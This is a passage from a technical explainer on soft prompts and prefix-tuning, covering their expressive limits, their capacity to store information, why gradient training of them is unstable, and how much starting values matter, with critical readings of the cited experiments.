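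Fine-tuning the nonlinear network can send each review to its own target, because the vectors entering that network differ between the reviews. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such pairs of examples with ten-entry vectors. Beyond a certain length, longer soft prompts did not reduce the error, while fine-tuning the nonlinear network brought it almost to zero. LoRA on the same network brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

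The original proof assumes one head and a set of attention matrices that lose no information, which real models rarely have. Meyer and colleagues proved a version without either assumption, which requires d to be larger than h² + 2h for a model with h heads and vectors of d entries. BERT's base model meets this condition, since it has 768 entries and the threshold is 168. They also found that such failures are typical. For most choices of target for inputs that share a token, no prompt can make a single layer fit the targets, even approximately.

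The conclusion is weaker for models with several layers, because a prompt can change attention patterns from the second layer on. Wang and colleagues call extending it to such models an open problem. They do prove that if a change in the input to any part of any layer always produces a smaller change in that part's output, a deep model never gives two different inputs exactly the same output, whatever the prompt. This condition fails once the prompt's vectors are large enough. When the researchers trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, the overall size of its vectors grew until the training error stopped falling, which fits the idea that training gets around the limit by enlarging them. It is unclear how much the limit matters in practice, because a model can give two reviews the same label without giving them identical vectors.

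Wang and colleagues also compared how many trainable numbers each method needs. For a one-layer model, they constructed sets of n examples that a soft prompt can memorise only if it has at least n vectors of d numbers each. LoRA needs at most a fixed multiple of n × d numbers for any such set. So on these examples a soft prompt cannot use far fewer numbers than LoRA, and it may need many more.

### How much new information fits in a prompt

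With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000 times as many six-token answers as discrete five-token prompts. For a fixed question, each prompt leads the model to one most likely answer, so five-token prompts can produce at most one in 30,000 of the six-token answers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, use the same counting argument to prove that short discrete prompts cannot produce every long answer.

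This count does not work for soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values. But a slight change to the prompt changes the model's output only slightly, so Meyer and colleagues count only prompts whose effects differ noticeably.

Suppose a prompt has p vectors of d entries, no vector is longer than r, and the output changes by at most L times as much as the prompt. If we accept errors of up to ε, the number of prompts that matter is at most about

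$$\left(\frac{3Lr}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dp}$$

If the model must also learn k unrelated answers of one vector each, the number of clearly different answer sets is about

$$\left(\frac{r}{3\varepsilon}\right)^{dk}$$

When the second number is larger than the first, most answer sets are out of reach. This happens when

$$k > p\cdot\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}$$

so the number of answers that a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. With r = 30, ε = 1 and L = 1,000, the fraction is about 5, and a 20-vector prompt can store arbitrary answers to about 99 questions. Beyond that, the reachable share of answer sets shrinks exponentially as k grows. The real figure for a deep model is probably much higher, because the values of L for successive layers multiply and the bound grows with their logarithm.

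The bound applies to arbitrary answers. If the shop labeled each review by tossing a coin, the prompt would have to store every label separately. But if the labels follow the reviews' sentiment, and the model already represents sentiment, one short prompt may work for an unlimited number of reviews. The theorem measures what share of all possible answer sets a prompt can produce, and that share could include all the useful ones.

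Meyer and colleagues also prove a cap on the number of answers that prompts of any length can produce. Attention takes weighted averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends roughly on how its vectors are distributed, and only finitely many distributions are noticeably different. The paper presents this result as the first formal proof that transformers degrade on long contexts. The cap is on the order of (2Lr)^d answers, which is too high to explain the failures people see. Even with L = 1, r = 30 and BERT's d = 768, it is more than 10^1,300.

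Yu and colleagues' other results on discrete prompts are closer to practice:

- If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its average effect on the answer fades. A task that the model fails without a prompt remains nearly as hard with one.
- If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, two questions with the same length and the same last token get almost the same probabilities for a given answer. The prompt, in effect, drowns out the question.
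- If the prompt's length is in proportion to the answer's, some models avoid both problems.

This pattern follows from how the prefix share changes with length. Training a soft prompt can partly compensate for this change, but a discrete prompt can only use embeddings from the vocabulary.

Yu and colleagues also show that deciding whether a good discrete prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves all of them quickly. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result is worst-case and covers prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. Soft prompts are not easy to find either, because gradient descent can get stuck in poor local minima.

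### Prompts as evidence

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* explains what a prompt can make a model do in terms of the model's training data. A language model learns from text by many writers on many subjects. The start of a new text doesn't identify which kind of source it came from, so the best prediction is a Bayesian average of the predictions for all the sources the model has learned, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far. A prompt changes these probabilities by adding evidence, but it cannot add a source whose probability was zero to begin with.

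Suppose a predictor has learned from coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After h heads in n tosses, its best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). We want a prompt that makes it behave as if the coin lands heads 20% of the time. A six-toss prompt gives an estimate of 0.125 if it has no heads and 0.25 if it has one, and each later toss still moves the estimate a lot. A prompt of 1,000 tosses with 200 heads gives 0.2006, and another toss that lands heads raises it only to 0.2014. A long enough prompt can therefore keep the estimate close to 20%, and the paper proves that the same holds for any single source included in the pretraining data.

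Now suppose the target is a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. The ideal predictor's estimate of the chance of heads starts at 0.5, rises to 0.68 after one head and levels off at 0.8 after many. Without a prompt, the pretrained predictor gives 0.67 after one head, which is close, but 0.92 after ten. After a prompt with 50 heads and 50 tails, ten heads in a row raise its estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.54. Tosses in a prompt narrow the predictor's distribution over the coin's bias to a single peak, but this task needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. The pretraining data included both kinds of coin, but not this mixture of them.

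According to the paper, prompting may also fail when a task needs behaviour unlike that of any source in pretraining. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2371 would not count as new, because pretraining would have included coins with similar biases. For large language models, it is hard to say which tasks are new, since nobody has a full description of the sources in their training data.

To test this, the researchers pretrained a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on tosses of coins with random biases, then tuned prompts of six positions, repeating each tuning run ten times. For the single coin, soft prompts reached the ideal score, but no six-toss prompt did. For the two-coin bag, soft prompts improved on the unprompted model but fell short of the ideal. Lengthening them to 25 vectors did not close the gap, although LoRA and full fine-tuning did so on the transformer.

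The theory strictly covers only prompts made of real tosses. Soft prompts are inputs that never appeared in pretraining, and they can put the model in internal states that no sequence of tosses produces. The two-coin result for soft prompts is therefore experimental. Training did not find a prompt that reaches the ideal, but this does not prove that none exists.

They also tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. The prompted model came close to the ideal on the two-coin bag and on coins with random biases, but its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 tosses used in tuning. An untrained model has no sources to weigh, so the Bayesian account cannot explain this success. Soft prompts had almost no effect on an untrained LSTM, so the ability seems to come from how transformers process their input.

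### Bringing out knowledge versus adding it

Petrov, Torr and Bibi summarized their results by saying that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a pretrained model already has but cannot teach it new ones. The sorting experiment supports this, since a one-vector prefix could not make a one-layer model reverse its sorting order. The claim is a useful rule of thumb but too strong as a general rule.

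In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested how much a prefix learns by itself. They trained prefixes to make GPT-2 Small do five language tasks, then repeated the training on a copy of the model with randomly reset weights. If a prefix only brings out knowledge the model already has, it should fail on the random copy. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the score for always giving the most common label.

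| Task | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of a word | 94.28 | 13.14 | 12.58 |
| Type of phrase | 86.66 | 35.98 | 35.66 |
| Type of named entity | 93.81 | 15.91 | 15.91 |
| Role of a phrase in the sentence | 85.46 | 33.36 | 33.36 |
| Whether two expressions mean the same thing | 90.54 | 78.33 | 78.33 |

On the random copy, the prefix learned which label was most common and almost nothing else. Even that improves on guessing labels at random, which would score about 2% on parts of speech. The prefix learned it from the training examples, since neither the random weights nor the input sentence contains that information. It is also the easiest thing for a prefix to learn, because the prefix only has to push the model towards the same answer for every input.

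The large difference between the first two columns is good evidence that most of the performance comes from the pretrained weights. It is weaker evidence about expressive power, because the proof about random transformers shows that the right soft prompt can make them do far more. Li and colleagues trained for one pass through the data with at most 200 vectors, and suggest that the noise in random weights hinders learning. A longer prompt or better training might have given better results.

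Another test in the same paper is harder to fit with the rule. The researchers gave every distinct word a part-of-speech label at random, so that "kettle" might always be a verb and "quickly" always a noun. GPT-2 cannot have learned this assignment in pretraining, yet a prefix on the pretrained model reached 74.48% accuracy. Always giving the most common label scored 6.58%, and a prefix on the random copy reached 7.66%.

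So the prefix added the arbitrary labels, and the pretrained weights supplied the ability to recognise words and respond to them differently. A 200-vector prefix for this model holds about 3.7 million numbers, plenty of room for a list of common words and their labels. The ordinary tasks also involved a little arbitrary labelling, because Li and colleagues gave each label a new output symbol with a fixed random vector. Even on the pretrained model, the prefix had to learn which symbol stood for "verb".

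Whether a task is new to the model is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt can teach it. A prefix learned most of the random labels, which were entirely new, but a prefix could not produce the reversed sorting order, which was a small variation on a familiar task. It is more useful to ask whether the frozen weights already separate the cases that the task treats differently, in a form that the prompt can use. If the shop wants to count complaints about late couriers as neutral, the rule is probably new to the model, but any model that distinguishes courier complaints from product complaints already makes the distinction the prompt needs.

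## Why learning a continuous prompt is hard

Training can miss a good setting of the vectors even when one exists. When Li and Liang trained the numbers in a prefix directly, training was unstable, and in preliminary experiments the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. The P-tuning paper describes similar trouble with vectors at the input layer and gives two causes, discreteness and association.

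### Discreteness and association

The discreteness argument concerns where a prompt starts and how far it can travel. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. After pretraining, a model's word embeddings are isolated points in the space of possible vectors.
2. Vectors that work well as prompts lie close to those points.
3. Gradient descent moves numbers only a short way from their starting values.
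4. A prompt that starts at random therefore stays in the empty space between words and settles in a poor local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues state the first and third steps and the conclusion. They don't state the second, but the argument needs it, because a random start in the space between words would do no harm if good prompts were common there.

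Association is the idea that neighbouring prompt vectors should depend on one another. In the written prompt "in which country", each word limits which other words make sense. A soft prompt stores its vectors separately, and Liu and colleagues wanted a mechanism to link them.

Ordinary training already links the vectors to some extent, because they all affect the same loss and each one's update depends on the current values of the others. Suppose a prompt has only two numbers, a and b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². When a is 0, gradient descent raises a if b is 2 and lowers it if b is −2. A frozen model's attention layers connect the prompt vectors in the same way. Adding an explicit link may still make good combinations easier to reach.

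### Do the premises hold?

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, whose embeddings are separate points in a 768-dimensional space with plenty of room between them. The same is true of any finite vocabulary. The frozen model still accepts any vector in that space, and its output changes smoothly as the vector changes.

The second premise is doubtful. Good prompts seem to be plentiful, since researchers looked for them close to the embeddings of arbitrary, unrelated text and found them. Isolated word embeddings also can't explain why training a prefix directly was unstable, because a prefix's keys and values have no fixed vocabulary.

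For the third premise, Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. It shows that if a neural network has an enormous number of trainable weights, gradient descent from a random start can fit the training data while moving the weights very little. Each weight can move so little because there are so many of them. If moving any weight by 1 changes the output by 0.0001, then moving each of 100 million weights by 0.0001 in the helpful direction changes the output by 1. The nine prompt vectors that Liu and colleagues used with BERT's base model have only 6,912 numbers, and each would have to move by about 1.4 for the same change.

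So the theorem does not apply to a soft prompt. Even if it did, it would be a poor reason for pessimism, because in its setting small movements are enough to fit the training data almost perfectly.

How far a prompt moves during training depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 in their tests with a frozen model. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a directly trained number would need about 10,000 steps to move by 0.1. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts without P-tuning's network, used a learning rate many thousands of times as high, and came within about a point of fine-tuning on the largest T5. Their vectors started from the embeddings of real words, so the result doesn't rule out problems with a random start, but it does show that training the vectors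 directly by gradient descent can work well.

The best evidence for a poor local minimum comes from *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which compared soft prompts with trainable vectors in every layer, essentially a prefix adapted to labelling tasks. One test was SQuAD 2.0, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or report that the passage contains none. Soft prompts got the same score, 50.2, on all three models, which have between 335 million and 750 million weights. Fine-tuning scored between 81.9 and 91.1, and vectors in every layer between 73.5 and 91.1.

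About half of the test questions have no answer, so a model that rejected every question would score about 50. The soft prompts had very probably learned to reject every question. Like always giving the most common label, this is easy for a prompt to learn, but it is hard to unlearn because a model that starts to attempt answers will get most of them wrong at first. Liu, Ji and colleagues suspect that the unanswerable questions caused the optimisation trouble.

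Even here, a local minimum is only one possible explanation. Another is that no soft prompt of that length can make these models extract answers well. On the older version of the test, where every question has an answer, soft prompts scored 12.0 on RoBERTa-large, while vectors in every layer scored 94.4.

### Telling a stuck run from an overfitted one

A continuous prompt can score poorly on new examples because its vectors fit the training examples poorly or because they overfit. Overfitting means that the vectors have adapted to accidents of the training examples, such as a customer's habit of writing "fine" in every complaint. If the training loss is high, training got stuck or stopped too early, or no good setting of the vectors exists. If the training loss is low and the score on new examples is still poor, the vectors have overfit.

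In Li and Liang's experiments, scores rose as they lengthened the prefix, up to 200 vectors for summarising news and 10 for describing tables, and then fell slightly. Prefixes beyond those lengths had a lower training loss than shorter ones, so the decline came from overfitting rather than from long prefixes being harder to train.

A longer prefix should be able to fit the training data about as well as a shorter one, because training can set the extra keys so that they receive very little attention. If the training loss rises with prefix length, the optimiser is almost certainly missing better settings. Li and Liang found that the loss fell with length, but any of their runs could still have stopped well short of the best prefix of its length.

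The diagnosis matters because overfitting and stuck training need different remedies. A shop whose labeller has overfitted needs more reviews or a shorter prompt. If training is stuck, more reviews probably won't help, and the shop should try another learning rate, a longer run or a new starting point.

### Training the vectors through a small network

Li and Liang dealt with the instability by reparameterising the prefix instead of training it directly. They trained a smaller table, with one row of 512 numbers for each prefix position, and a feedforward network that turns each row into that position's keys and values for every layer. After training, they kept only the resulting prefix.

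The network is much larger than the prefix it produces. In GPT-2 Medium, the keys and values for one position take up 49,152 numbers, so the network's final step alone needs 512 × 49,152 weights, or about 25 million. The stored five-vector prefix has about 250,000 numbers. The often-quoted figure that prefix-tuning learns 0.1% of the model's parameters covers only the stored prefix and leaves out the network.

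P-tuning uses a different network that directly addresses the association between prompt vectors. An LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time, processes the prompt positions in both directions, so its output at each position depends on all the others. A two-layer feedforward network then turns each output into a prompt vector. Liu and colleagues chose its activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero, to "encourage discreteness", but the resulting vectors need not be close to word embeddings.

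Neither network can make a prompt more expressive, because training the vectors directly could, in principle, reach any vectors that a network produces. If a network helps, it does so by changing the path that training takes.

One likely effect of training a prefix through a network is larger steps. Suppose a prefix number is the sum of 512 products, each a trained weight times an intermediate value of about 0.1. At Li and Liang's default learning rate of 0.00005, direct training moves the prefix number by about 0.00005 per step. Training through the network moves each of the 512 weights by that amount, so if all the changes push the same way, the prefix number moves by 512 × 0.1 × 0.00005, or about 0.0026, which is about fifty times as far. If so, a much higher learning rate should provide some of the same benefit, which fits the success of Lester and colleagues without a network.

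### The theory that ties keys to values

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*. In direct training, the key and the value at each prefix position are unrelated sets of numbers, whereas the network computes both from the same row of the small table. Le and colleagues argue that this shared origin lets training recover a good prefix from fewer examples.

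They prove it for a simplified model with one attention head and one position. The data come from a true prefix plus random noise, and the learner fits a prefix with more vectors than the true one. A vector with key k and value v adds to the head's output in proportion to

$$e^{\,b + k \cdot x}\, v$$

where x is the input and b sets the vector's overall strength. Now replace this vector with two that have the same key and half the strength each, and give them the values v + δ and v − δ. Their contributions add up to exactly the original one, whatever δ is. No amount of data can reveal δ, so the learner may end up far from the true values.

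If the key and value must come from the same numbers, shifting the value also shifts the key. The two copies then respond differently to x, so their errors no longer cancel exactly and can be detected from data.

Without sharing, the error in the estimated vectors has been proved to shrink as slowly as 1/log n in some cases, where n is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error means squaring the number of examples, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. With sharing, the proved rates imply that halving the error takes a little more than four times as many examples if one fitted vector corresponds to each true one, and a little more than sixteen times as many if several fitted vectors are close to the same true one.

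These theorems explain little of the original puzzle. They assume that the learner has already found the best fit to the data, so they can't explain why gradient descent gets stuck or becomes unstable. They also measure the distance between the learned vectors and the true ones, but the cancelling pair shows that a prefix can be far from the true one and still produce exactly the right output. Slow recovery of the vectors therefore need not make a shop's labels any worse.

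An image classification experiment by Le and colleagues gives more direct support. They used the same vector as the basis for both key and value, without a network. On all five datasets, which include images of birds, dogs and cars, this did much better than training separate vectors, and so gave much of the benefit of the full network. Sharing also halves the number of trainable parameters, which could account for some of the gain.

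The theory can't explain P-tuning's network, however, because the frozen model already computes a soft prompt's keys and values from the same input vector. Le and colleagues offer this shared origin as a partial explanation of why soft prompts work.

### Where the network helped

The table compares the two ways of training a prefix in Le and colleagues' main experiments. The image results are averages over the five datasets and five runs. Higher is better in every row.

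| Task | Measure | Trained directly | Through the network | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing restaurants | BLEU | 68.0 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Describing encyclopedia facts | BLEU | 53.5 | 54.5 | 46.5 |
| Summarising news | ROUGE-L | 29.89 | 34.36 | 37.25 |
| Classifying images | Accuracy (%) | 82.32 | 88.28 | 88.54 |

The network helped in every row, but by varying amounts. On the restaurant task, a directly trained prefix already matched fine-tuning, and Li and Liang also described the loss from direct training as slight. On news summaries and images, a directly trained prefix was weak, and the network made it competitive.

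Among the three language tasks, the network's gain is largest for the summaries, which have 225,000 examples, and smallest for the encyclopedia facts, which have 22,000. If the network helped mainly by saving data, its gain should be largest where examples are scarce. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways, including the measure of quality.

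Liu, Ji and colleagues tested the network on RoBERTa-large across a range of prompt lengths and got mixed results. It helped at almost every length on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on CoNLL04, which involves finding names in text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it did about as well as direct training. On CoNLL12, which asks who did what to whom, direct training was consistently better. In three of the four tasks, the network reached its best score with a shorter prompt than direct training did, so comparing them at a single length could mislead.

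A later published version of the P-tuning paper compares the LSTM with a plain feedforward network and with training the prompt vectors directly. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, both networks generally beat direct training. The blogger firrice (2024) adds, in notes on the paper, that direct training fell far behind on some tasks. If the feedforward network processes each position separately, as the one in prefix-tuning does, it cannot pass information between neighbouring vectors. Its success would then suggest that association between the vectors was the less important of the two difficulties.

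Given these results, it is worth testing on each task whether reparameterisation helps. Training the prompt directly takes less memory, because there is no large temporary network to store, and sometimes produces a better prompt.

### How slow is slow?

Soft prompts have a reputation for training slowly. In their tests with 32 training examples, Liu and colleagues used 3,500 training steps, up from 250 in an earlier method, because the prompt vectors needed more. They were also training the model's weights, so the vectors seem to learn slowly even when the rest of the model can adapt.

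Learning a continuous prompt can take less time than fine-tuning. For the task of describing encyclopedia facts, Li and Liang trained a prefix for five passes through the data at 0.2 hours each and fine-tuned for ten passes at 0.3 hours each, which comes to one hour for the prefix and three for fine-tuning. They chose these settings to get good scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how soon each method could have stopped.

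Depth probably explains part of the difference. A soft prompt's effect has to pass through every layer above it to reach the answer, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as a Complementary Optimizer to Gradient Descent*, attribute its slow training to the complexity of the space that gradient descent has to search. Vectors in the upper layers affect the answer more directly. When Liu, Ji and colleagues put trainable vectors in only some of the 24 layers of BERT-large, the upper layers always gave better scores than the same number of lower ones. On RTE, vectors in layers 17 to 24 did almost as well as vectors in all 24.

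Li and colleagues' survey describes two changes to how a soft prompt is built. Residual prompt tuning adds the trained vector to the output of a small network applied to that vector. The network then only has to learn a correction, which makes training faster and less sensitive to settings, though the method still performs worse than full fine-tuning. Decomposed prompt tuning builds the prompt as the product of two small matrices. It uses fewer parameters but still converges slowly.

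### Smoothing the loss

Another line of work tries to make training results vary less between random seeds. In *PTP*, Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) retrained the method from *P-Tuning v2* on RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. Its scores had 8 to 12 times the variance of fine-tuning on the three tasks they report. They also averaged below the published scores, by 1.8 points on RTE, 0.9 on BoolQ and 1.4 on a word-meaning task. So someone who repeats the training once should expect a score somewhat below the published one.

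Chen and colleagues traced the instability to a jagged loss. They shifted the embeddings slightly in two directions, plotted the loss and found sharp peaks close together. To smooth them out, they followed each ordinary training step with a second step on a disturbed copy of the same examples. They tried four kinds of disturbance:

- random noise on some of the input's embeddings
- random words replaced by a blank marker
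- words swapped for similar ones that mislead the model
- small changes to the embeddings, calculated to raise the loss as much as possible

The last kind of disturbance worked best. With BERT-large, it raised the average SuperGLUE score by 1.94 points over the method from *P-Tuning v2*. On BoolQ, it raised the score from 75.8 to 78.3, just above fine-tuning's 77.7. The disturbances also reduced the variance between seeds on all eight tasks.

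The drop in variance is more convincing than the gains in score. The team measured those gains on development sets that it also used to select its models, and each batch gets two updates instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from extra training. The explanation is less secure than the results. A jagged surface could plausibly make training erratic, but the plots only show sensitivity to changes in the input, which stays the same from one seed to the next.

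### Restarts from a language model

If gradient descent gets stuck, one can move the prompt somewhere else and continue from there. On a satellite-image task with fixed training examples, Guo and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values could change the final accuracy by up to nine points. They used this to argue that gradient descent searches only near the current prompt, and they used a language model to suggest larger moves.

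Their method alternates between gradient descent and suggestions from a language model. Gradient descent runs for a few dozen steps, and the program saves prompts along the way, converts each one into the nearest words, and measures how well the resulting text works. It then sends the best texts, with their losses and accuracies, to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and instructs the model to write three better ones. In one such request, "a precise satellite view of" had an accuracy of 20% and "a crisp high-definition image of" had 50%. The embeddings of the new texts become the next starting points for gradient descent. After a few rounds, gradient descent runs to the end without interruption.

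Guo and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines and a smaller spread between seeds. The improvement suggests that ordinary runs were stopping at worse settings than they could have reached, which is the part of the discreteness argument that has held up best. But the language model receives only words that approximate the trained vectors. The method also needs a task that can be conveyed to the model in a few short phrases and scores, such as labelling photographs.

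### The topological loss

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, tried to speed up soft prompt tuning. They treated the vectors of a soft prompt as a cloud of points and studied its shape by linking every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increasing the distance. As the distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. They recorded how long clusters and loops lasted as the distance grew, repeated this at different stages of training, and compared the results with accuracy. Accuracy was higher when clusters lasted longer (a rank correlation of 0.87) and somewhat higher when there were fewer loops (−0.32 between the number of loops and accuracy).

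They then added a penalty to the usual loss. One part of it is small when all the points are about equally far from their nearest neighbours, and the other discourages pairs that are very close together or very far apart. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{clusters}} + L_{\text{loops}})$$

with λ set to 1. At λ = 10 the penalty overwhelmed the task and training didn't converge.

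The correlation supports this design less than it seems to, because the team measured shape and accuracy repeatedly during training. Cluster lifetimes and accuracy both rose, so they could correlate strongly even if the shape had no effect on the answers.

The main result is a speed-up on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With Gemma-2B-IT, the number of iterations fell from 118 with an ordinary soft prompt to 62. A prefix took 96 and the method from *P-Tuning v2* took 74, so the gain over the best existing method was 12 iterations. Larger models already needed few iterations, so the saving was smaller. Qwen1.5-14B went from 7 to 4.

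These figures count the iterations until the model solved all ten of its training problems, so they measure how fast a prompt can memorise. On 100 new problems, the ordinary soft prompt scored 14.2% and the new method 20.5%. Perfect accuracy on the training problems and 14.2% on new ones is clearly overfitting by the test described above, and memorising faster does not fix it. The gain of about six points on new problems is more useful to someone who wants a working prompt. But a rival method that blocks out unhelpful parts of the prompt scored 19.8%, and with 100 test problems, the 0.7-point difference between the two methods is less than one problem.

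The low learning rate may also have made the ordinary soft prompt slow to train. All the methods used 0.00005, with starting values typically about 0.02 in size. With ten problems in batches of eight, each pass took two steps, so 300 passes took about 600. The learning rate rose briefly and then fell steadily to zero, averaging about half its peak. Each number could therefore move by only about 0.015, which is less than its typical starting size. The third premise of the discreteness argument therefore holds in this experiment because of the chosen settings. A higher learning rate might have cut the 118 iterations without any new penalty.

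## How much the starting point matters

If training moves the vectors only a short way, their starting values can determine how good the finished prompt is. Sensitivity to initialisation is how much the final scores vary when only the starting values change. The shop could measure it by training its review labeller several times from different starting values, keeping the reviews, their order and the settings the same.

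The spread between seeds can reflect more than the starting point. If the vectors start as random numbers, a new seed changes both the starting values and the order of the data. If they start as the embeddings of fixed words, a new seed changes only the order of the data and any other randomness in training, but runs can still differ widely. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that trains an image for the model to see along with each question. ART always starts from the same image, yet its three runs on the ToolMind task ended between 68.4% and 83.2%.

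### Starting points in use

Researchers choose the starting values in seven main ways:

- Random numbers are the simplest choice. Lester and colleagues drew them from between −0.5 and 0.5, and Li and Liang from between 0 and 1.
- Common words supply ready-made embeddings. Lester and colleagues drew words from the 5,000 most common tokens in T5's vocabulary.
- Class labels are the answers the model should give, such as "positive" and "negative". Any vectors left over start as common words.
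- Task words describe the job, such as "summarization".
- A written instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", gives the soft prompt the same effect as that text before training begins.
- A pretrained prompt is one that somebody has already trained on other tasks.
- A neutral token, such as a space, leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

A prefix consists of keys and values, so it cannot start as word embeddings. Li and Liang instead ran the chosen words through the frozen model and started the prefix from the internal vectors it produced.

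Random starting vectors can differ greatly depending on the range their numbers are drawn from. Two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means that they point the same way. For numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the similarity is about 0. Li and Liang used the first range and Lester and colleagues the second, so Li and Liang's vectors began much more alike, and a poor result with one range may not carry over to the other.

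### Starting with few examples

Li and Liang found that the starting point matters a great deal when training data is scarce. They tested training sets of 50 to 500 examples. For each size, they drew five training sets, trained with two seeds on each, and averaged the scores over the ten runs. They chose settings and stopping times on a development set 30% as large as the training set, or 15 examples at the smallest size.

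Prefixes that started from random values gave low scores that varied widely. Starting from real words gave much higher scores, even when the words were irrelevant, such as "elephant", and task words gave slightly higher scores still. Li and Liang suggest that real words help because they change the pretrained model's behaviour as little as possible. This fits the perplexity test on Qwen3, where an untrained prefix of 500 vectors badly disrupted the model. But scores in the low-data runs also varied because of the training examples and the seed, so their spread overstates the sensitivity to the start.

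Random starts were not the worst in a later comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Concentrate Attention*, trained five-vector soft prompts for RoBERTa-large on 64 examples, drawn equally from two datasets, and tested them on a third. The task in SST-2 is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

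| Start | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65.51 | 49.60 |
| Class labels | 64.21 | 49.33 |
| Random words from the vocabulary | 62.03 | 50.45 |
| Words from the 1,000 most frequent | 62.15 | 49.45 |
| Words from the task's data | 67.29 | 48.04 |
| Standard deviation across starts | 2.25 | 0.87 |

On SST-2, the starting point affected the results. With a random starting point, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.65 points, so an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 0.84 points (2.65/√10). The averages for the five kinds of starting point differ by more than that. But for someone who trains only once, the seed matters at least as much as the kind of starting point.

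Guessing gives about 50% on QNLI, so none of the prompts worked. The spread on this task is smaller because the method failed from all five starts, so it isn't evidence that the method is reliable.

The training settings probably made the starting point matter more than it had to. With 64 examples in batches of 32, 300 passes took 600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, each number in the prompt could move by at most about 0.012. The trained prompts therefore stayed very close to their starting points, so the comparison is nearly a test of which untrained prompt works best.

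Li and colleagues also reduced the spread by adding two terms to the loss, one that raises the share of attention on the prompt and one that makes this attention steadier across inputs. On SST-2, the standard deviation across the five starts fell from 2.25 to 1.14, and mean accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.2%.

### Starting from a space

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, argues for starting with a soft prompt that leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The task is to find objects in images, such as aircraft in aerial photographs or defects in wood, after training on ten annotated images. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, accepts images and text and stays frozen during training. The soft prompt consists of one to three vectors placed between the image and the object names, and each vector starts as the embedding of a space character.

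The argument is that adding a space doesn't change the meaning of the request, so training starts at the frozen model's own level of performance. Updates then change the prompt only where that lowers the loss. Starting with meaningful text, such as the name of an object, changes the request from the outset, and training must first undo any harm this does. The idea comes from residual networks, whose layers by default pass their input on unchanged.

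A space token is only an approximately neutral starting point because, like any added token, it takes some attention away from the rest of the input and shifts the output slightly. LoRA can start with no change to the output because one of its two matrices is initially all zeros. Even from a harmless starting point, training on ten images can make the model worse on new ones.

To test the argument, the team compared five starting points on nine datasets. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when boxes have the right label and fit the object closely. The last two rows repeat the space start with new seeds, and each is an average of the paper's scores for the individual datasets.

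| Start | Average score |
|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 8.9 |
| Space | 12.4 |
| Random numbers | 9.9 |
| Task word ("detect") | 9.6 |
| Object names | 9.0 |
| Average of all word embeddings | 7.5 |
| Space, second seed | 8.7 |
| Space, third seed | 9.1 |

In the original comparison, the space start led by 2.5 points and beat the frozen model on all eight datasets where the methods scored meaningfully above zero. Most of that lead disappeared with two more seeds, which did about as well as using no soft prompt and each scored below the frozen model on three of the eight datasets. Over three seeds, the space start averages 10.1, close to the 9.9 from a single run that started from random numbers. The other starts also had only one run each, so the experiment cannot show which start is best. The argument for a neutral start is still plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

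To check whether the variation came from testing, the team tested the same trained prompts three times. The standard deviation across these tests was at most 0.51 points on any dataset, while the standard deviation between training runs ranged from 12% to 43% of the dataset's average score. The paper attributes the variation between runs to different random starting values, which lead training to different solutions. But the method starts every run from the same space embedding, so the cause is more likely to be the order of the training data or some other randomness in training. By the definition above, this variation is a spread between seeds, not sensitivity to initialisation.

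LoRA's scores varied less than the soft prompt's on six of the eight datasets. The soft prompt's standard deviation was on average 7.9 times LoRA's, but the median ratio was only 3.6, because one dataset had a ratio of 36.9. On that dataset, LoRA's three runs had similar scores but averaged only 5.0, well below the frozen model's 9.3, so the small spread was no advantage.

### Does a larger model remove the problem?

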